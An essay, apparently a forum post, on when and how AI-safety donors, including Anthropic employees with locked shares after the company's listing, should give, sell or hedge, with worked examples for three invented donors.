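Before the listing, people on the EA Forum disagreed widely about how much Anthropic's employees would give. One commenter, using made-up figures, arrived at $7.5 billion over twenty years. Another thought the total would be $250 million to $1 billion, because even people who say they earn money to give it away typically donate about 5% of their income. The employees' pledges were worth about $20 billion at the listing price, before the company's match, so the lower estimate looks much too low as a measure of what they have promised. It could still be roughly right about how much charities will receive in the next few years.

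In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the historian Benjamin Soskis said that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects AI donors to act with more urgency. Choosing where to give $50 million also takes a lot of thought, and Anthropic's employees are busy. One commenter worried that many would put the decision off until AI had transformed the world.

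AI safety funding would change a great deal if donors gave even a modest share of what they intend to give. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Five percent of that would equal the total that the main safety funders expect to give in 2026.

### When giving now works as a counter-hedge

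A grant made today pays for the same research whether AI shares later triple or crash. Compared with holding AI shares, it shifts a donor's impact away from scenarios where other funders are richest. In that sense, it is a counter-hedge that donors can make without a brokerage account.

Suppose other donors' safety grants will double if AI advances slowly and quadruple if it advances quickly, and that the work is as urgent in the slow world as it is now. With a need ratio of 2 and γ at 1, a later dollar does half as much good as a dollar today in either world, so an investment would have to double to match giving now.

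In the earlier calculation for a field with 60% of its wealth in Anthropic, grants fell by 15% in the slow world and rose by 70% in the fast one. If Anthropic's shareholders give little, however, a later dollar does 18% more good than one today in both worlds, so waiting becomes the better choice unless starting early makes a grant considerably more effective.

A 2025 LessWrong essay urged shareholders in AI labs to sell and donate most of the stock they meant for safety. It compared a growing charity to a growing company, because money now lets the charity hire people who can later train others. The essay argued that this mattered most in policy, where advocates need years to build relationships with legislators and an AI accident could create a sudden chance to pass a law. It estimated that safety advocates spent only about $10 million a year to influence US policy, while industry figures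 had announced plans to spend more than $100 million opposing regulation.

Giving now is a poor counter-hedge against a crash. By then the charity will have spent the grant, and if it hired ten people, it may have to lay them off because its other donors have become poorer. A donor can reduce this risk by paying for a year of reserves as well as new staff, though money held in reserve doesn't fund any work in the meantime.

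### The argument for waiting

MacAskill advises large donors to do nearly the opposite and keep most of their money invested for now. In a 2026 Forethought podcast episode, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson suggest that AI investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold.

Manifund reports that MacAskill's draft suggested a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund argues for 30–50% instead, because new organizations need time to find out what works and earn trust, and donors need practice. It also doubts that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment is a good way to keep humans in control.

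A comment on the Manifund post quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calling MacAskill's view "bonkers". Mowshowitz thinks that by the time the investments pay off, either humanity will have lost or safety funding will be abundant. He leaves out the possibility that the outcome is still open and money is short. But someone who owns AI shares is unlikely to have money in that case unless their shares do well while other funders' don't.

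The disagreement is partly about what the money is for. Manifund's author thinks MacAskill cares more about making a good future better than about preventing catastrophe, and donors may find better ways to improve a good future once they can see what kind of future is coming.

Forethought accepts that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A likely reason is that a donor could spend $50,000 this year without running out of excellent grants, but not $5 billion. MacAskill also worries that scaling up charity may require years of real-world trial and error that no amount of AI labor can shorten.

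One good reason for small donors to wait is that they may know more in a year. A LessWrong commenter gave illustrative numbers: they would normally hold back a donation only if they expected to earn more than 70% on it in a year, but they would accept 40% because they might change their mind about the best cause. Others replied that people learn which charities are good by funding them, so nobody will produce better information if everyone waits for it.

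### What each investment protects against

| Choice | When it pays | Main cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give now | Buys the same work in every world, worth most if much more money is coming | No growth, and nothing left for a crash | Anyone with cash or shares they may sell |
| Cash or short-term bonds | Hold their value when AI shares fall | Little growth | Anyone |
| Broad index funds | When companies in general do well | Still include large AI companies | Anyone, including most people with a donor-advised fund |
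| AI shares other than Anthropic | When AI profits rise, even if a rival beats Anthropic | Likely to fall when other funders' wealth falls | Anyone with a brokerage account |
| Anthropic shares already owned | When Anthropic does well and other safety donors are rich | Dependence on one company | Current shareholders |
| Put options on AI shares | When AI shares fall sharply before the options expire | The price of the options, usually lost | Mostly people without a lock-up |

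Some other AI companies own part of Anthropic, so their shares aren't fully independent of it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the listing and Google 13.4%. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft also bought shares in a private sale at the same time. For most of the buyers, these stakes are small compared with their other assets, so their shares can still do well if Anthropic fails. But a donor who wants to prepare for that outcome should check a fund's holdings before assuming it offers much protection.

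A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date, so it gains value when the share price falls. Suppose a put costs $10, pays $50 if AI shares crash, and otherwise pays nothing. If a crash has a 15% chance, the put pays $7.50 on average, so the donor loses an average of $2.50, a quarter of the purchase price.

The put could still be worth buying if a dollar did much more good after a crash. Suppose a crash halves other funders' spending and γ is 1. If the need for safety work doesn't change, the put does about 30% more good than holding the $10 in cash. If need falls by a third because AI has disappointed people, the put does about 5% less good than cash. Someone who thinks crashes mostly signal slow AI progress should therefore prefer cash, which doesn't expire and whose only cost is the growth it misses.

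### The case for selling lab shares early

Selling and donating are separate decisions. An Anthropic shareholder can sell, buy an index fund or other AI shares, and decide later what to give. Besides the field's overexposure to Anthropic, the main reason to sell is that a single company's stock is very risky without offering a higher return on average.

*The Risk of Concentrating Wealth in a Single Asset* (Dickens, 2022) measured this using American shares from 1960 to 2015. Shares in large companies had an average volatility of 40%, compared with about 16% for the whole US market. Shares in the largest 1% of companies were less volatile, at 27%. Anthropic is now in that group by value, though it is far younger than most of the others.

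A $100 investment in a typical single stock in 1973, with a volatility of 30%, would have grown to $4,500 on average by the end of 2013. At the same volatility, $100 in a global mix of shares, bonds and real assets, bought with 3:1 leverage, would have grown to $114,000. Dickens warns that bonds did unusually well in those years. The calculation also assumes very cheap borrowing, so the gap is probably much smaller today.

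The 2025 essay added that selling gives a donor more choices, because cash can go to a good project the week it appears, while shares in a private company can't. It also said that lab shares would probably do best if AI advanced quickly, which is when donors would most regret not having spent sooner. A commenter favored selling while several labs were still close competitors, because if a less careful company took the lead, donors would wish they had already sold their Anthropic shares to fund work on regulation.

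People who ignored this advice did well financially. In early 2026 Anthropic let employees sell up to $10 million of shares each, around the time investors valued the company at $380 billion. Buyers wanted more shares than employees would sell. By the listing in November, the company's value had nearly quadrupled, though the price per share rose by less. For someone who sold and donated the proceeds, a dollar donated in spring 2026 would have to do more than three times as much good as a dollar donated in 2027 to make up for the lost gain. Someone who sold and bought other AI shares would have given up less, though the amount depends a lot on which shares they bought. These results don't show that selling was a bad decision at the time, since the price could also have fallen.

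Some readers of the essay doubted that a shortage of money was holding safety work back. One thought Coefficient Giving could already have spent ten times as much, and blamed excessive caution and slow growth in grantmaking. If that reader is right, more donations to the usual grantmakers would help little, but a shareholder who personally looked for neglected projects could help a lot.

### Limits on selling

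Contracts are the main obstacle. Before the listing, they barred employees and investors from selling their shares without Anthropic's permission, and even from borrowing against them. The current lock-up allows some sales before its final date. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), officers, current and former staff, and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Those shares are worth about $26 billion at the November 24 closing price.

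Up to 303 million more shares, including some held by outside investors, can be sold or given away starting December 15, and the same number starting January 5. Another 353 million follow on January 19, 353 million on February 2, and about 1.7 billion soon after Anthropic reports its annual results. So many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock before spring, but some could donate part of it this month.

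Large sales would lower the price. A writer on LessWrong estimated that selling a tenth of the company evenly over six months would lower it by 8%, but the figure came from a quick question to Claude, and the writer called it unstable. If the price fell steadily, the sellers would lose about 4% on average, less than half of what the shares lost on their second day of trading. A tenth of the company is about 1.3 billion shares, fewer than will become available to sell by early February. The release dates are public, so investors may already have allowed for some of the selling.

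Sales by the founders might do more damage, because investors could read them as a loss of confidence. A lower share price would also make raising money more expensive for Anthropic. Donors would see this as a drawback if they think the company makes AI safer, but might not if they think it speeds up a dangerous race.

Selling shares has little effect on who controls Anthropic, because the founders' special share carries most of the general vote. An employee with a million ordinary shares, worth about $82 million, has less than 0.01% of that vote. According to Zinner, the general vote elects only three of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's filing, employees will also receive separate Class E stock, which has no economic value but votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust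 that appoints most of the board. Employees presumably keep that power if they sell their ordinary shares.

Tax matters more. Dickens put the top rate on investment gains at 33.3% for Californians in 2022. Someone who paid that rate to move from a single stock to a global portfolio with moderate borrowing would need about 11 years to recover the cost through lower risk, which is too long for a donor who expects AI to transform the world by 2030. At a 15% rate, it would take 4.4 years.

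Donors can avoid this tax by giving shares directly to a charity or putting them in a donor-advised fund. But Dickens notes that these funds usually charge about 0.6% a year, offer only a few mutual funds and can pay only registered charities. A LessWrong user who put a good part of their wealth in one regretted it a year later, after deciding that the best opportunities weren't charities. A private foundation can invest more freely, but is probably worth the expense only for someone with about $10 million or more.

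Owning AI shares may also affect a donor's judgment. A LessWrong commenter thought that a small investor's purchases hardly affect AI companies, but give the investor a reason to cheer for an AI boom and play down the danger. Someone who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic gave a similar reason. This effect is hard to measure, but it probably matters most for people whose main contribution is their opinion, such as grantmakers and policy researchers. Holding an index fund instead avoids most of it.

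### Private shares that other donors can't buy

Dickens advises against owning a single stock, but makes an exception for some employees of small private companies. Such an employee may be the only one in a group of like-minded donors who can own the company's shares. Keeping them makes the employee's own wealth riskier but diversifies the group's combined wealth. The exception applies only if the holding isn't too large a part of that combined wealth.

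Anthropic's shares were a doubtful case for this exception even before the listing, because safety donors already owned so many, and now anyone can buy them. The exception better fits an OpenAI employee who wants to fund safety research, as long as OpenAI stays private. Few individual safety donors can buy OpenAI's shares, and the shares would probably do well if OpenAI beat Anthropic, which is when much of the field would be short of money. The OpenAI Foundation would also be richer in that case, so the exception is weaker for anyone who expects the foundation to spend heavily on the same work.

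### Donation trades

Donors with cash and donors with locked shares could in principle help each other. Suppose Alice has $100,000 and wants to fund a campaign to pause AI, which she expects lab-linked donors to ignore for years. Bob works at Anthropic and wants to fund alignment research, which he expects to have plenty of money by 2028. Alice gives $100,000 now to the research group Bob wants to fund. A year later, Bob gives $200,000 to Alice's campaign.

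If Bob thinks research money does three times as much good now as later, he has bought $300,000 worth of later research for $200,000. If Alice thinks her campaign can use money equally well in either year, she has doubled her donation. If they both wanted to fund the same work, they would not need to trade, since Alice could give now and Bob later.

But Alice has to trust Bob. He can't offer his shares as security until the lock-up ends, and an informal promise to donate is hard to enforce in court. If his money is in a donor-advised fund, the organization that runs the fund has the final say over grants, and it can't pay for a campaign that isn't a registered charity. Bob might also come to think the campaign is harmful. The LessWrong post that suggested these trades warns that they go badly between people who only partly share each other's goals.

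If Bob promises to repay Alice in a fixed number of shares, she has in effect bought Anthropic stock, and her campaign gets the least money when Anthropic does badly. If he promises dollars, he is most likely to break the promise after Anthropic's stock crashes. Alice could ask for more than $200,000 to cover the risk, or keep the trade small enough that she could bear to lose it.

People have proposed a similar swap between a donor whose money is in a donor-advised fund and one who can give to lobbying groups. Donors would need a lawyer for this, because US rules bar them from using these funds for private benefit, and a swap that pays for someone else's gift to a political candidate could break campaign finance law.

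### A saver with $50,000 in index funds

The next three donors are invented to show how the reasoning works, and none of it is financial advice.

The saver wants to support technical safety research and has set aside money for emergencies, including losing their job to AI. For this saver, when to give probably matters more than what to own. In the worked example with an AI share and a neutral asset, the better investment did at most about 20% more good when other funders spent at least twice as much in the fast world. In Kaufman's example, giving early did 73% more good than splitting the donation.

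The saver could pay for two $25,000 pilot projects now, or give to a fund that finds such projects. If the saver's index funds have grown, donating the shares directly would avoid tax on the gain. A more cautious saver might give $30,000 now and keep $20,000 in cash in case AI shares crash and good projects lose their funding.

The choice would change if Anthropic's employees turned out to give slowly, because the saver would have less reason to hurry. It would also change if the saver wanted to fund critics of AI companies, who may stay short of money for years. The saver could then spread gifts out, and might do more good by moving some savings into AI shares, if owning them didn't undermine the criticism.

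### An Anthropic employee with locked shares

Suppose an early employee has 600,000 shares and has pledged half to charity with a three-for-one match. The pledge and match come to 1.2 million shares, which would be worth about $98 million at the November 24 price or $66 million at $55 a share. The 300,000 unpledged shares are worth about $25 million at the November 24 price.

Until the lock-up ends, this person can do little about the risk except donate or sell shares as they come free. Meanwhile, they can choose charities, hire someone to assess grants and decide in advance what fraction to sell on each date. A fixed plan helps because people are tempted to wait for the old price to return after a fall, and for a higher one after a rise. Forethought also suggests that donors who fear their values will drift could irrevocably give their money to an independent foundation.

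The field's dependence on Anthropic is a reason for an employee to sell most of the shares meant for safety work once they can, and to donate a large part soon after. They should keep more if public information gives them good reason to think Anthropic will greatly outperform other AI companies. They can't legally use unpublished information from work to time a sale. They should also keep more if their colleagues sell quickly, since the field would then depend less on Anthropic. If the charities they favor can't use all the money they already have, it would make more sense to diversify and wait than to donate at once.

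### A $200 million foundation with no AI shares

If this foundation spent its $200 million all at once, it would be too large to be a marginal funder, since that is about 11% of what the main safety funders expect to give in 2026. The 5% payout rule requires it to give about $10 million a year. It could give $40 million a year for several years and still have a substantial reserve.

A reserve in cash or short-term bonds would be unusually useful in a field whose funders own so many AI shares. If other funders' grants fell by 15% from the 2026 level in the slow world, the shortfall would be roughly $280 million a year, and the foundation's whole endowment could cover about 70% of one year's shortfall. The foundation could also use its money now to pay for work that Anthropic's shareholders might take over after their lock-ups end, though it should ask them before relying on that.

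Cash is less useful to the foundation if AI advances quickly but Anthropic loses to a rival. A modest holding in other AI companies would gain value in that case. Put options would be harder to justify, because US tax rules penalize private foundations for investments that jeopardize their charitable purpose, and options attract particular scrutiny.

The need ratio could change this plan. If the foundation's staff thought safety money did four times as much good in the fast world as in the slow one, other funders' AI shares probably wouldn't be enough, and the foundation should own a lot of AI stock too. The staff should also look at what Anthropic's donors give in the second half of 2027. If those donors quickly fund most of the good research proposals, the foundation could move its grants to work they avoid. If they give little, the foundation's $40 million a year will do more good than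 it expected, and it may want to spend more.
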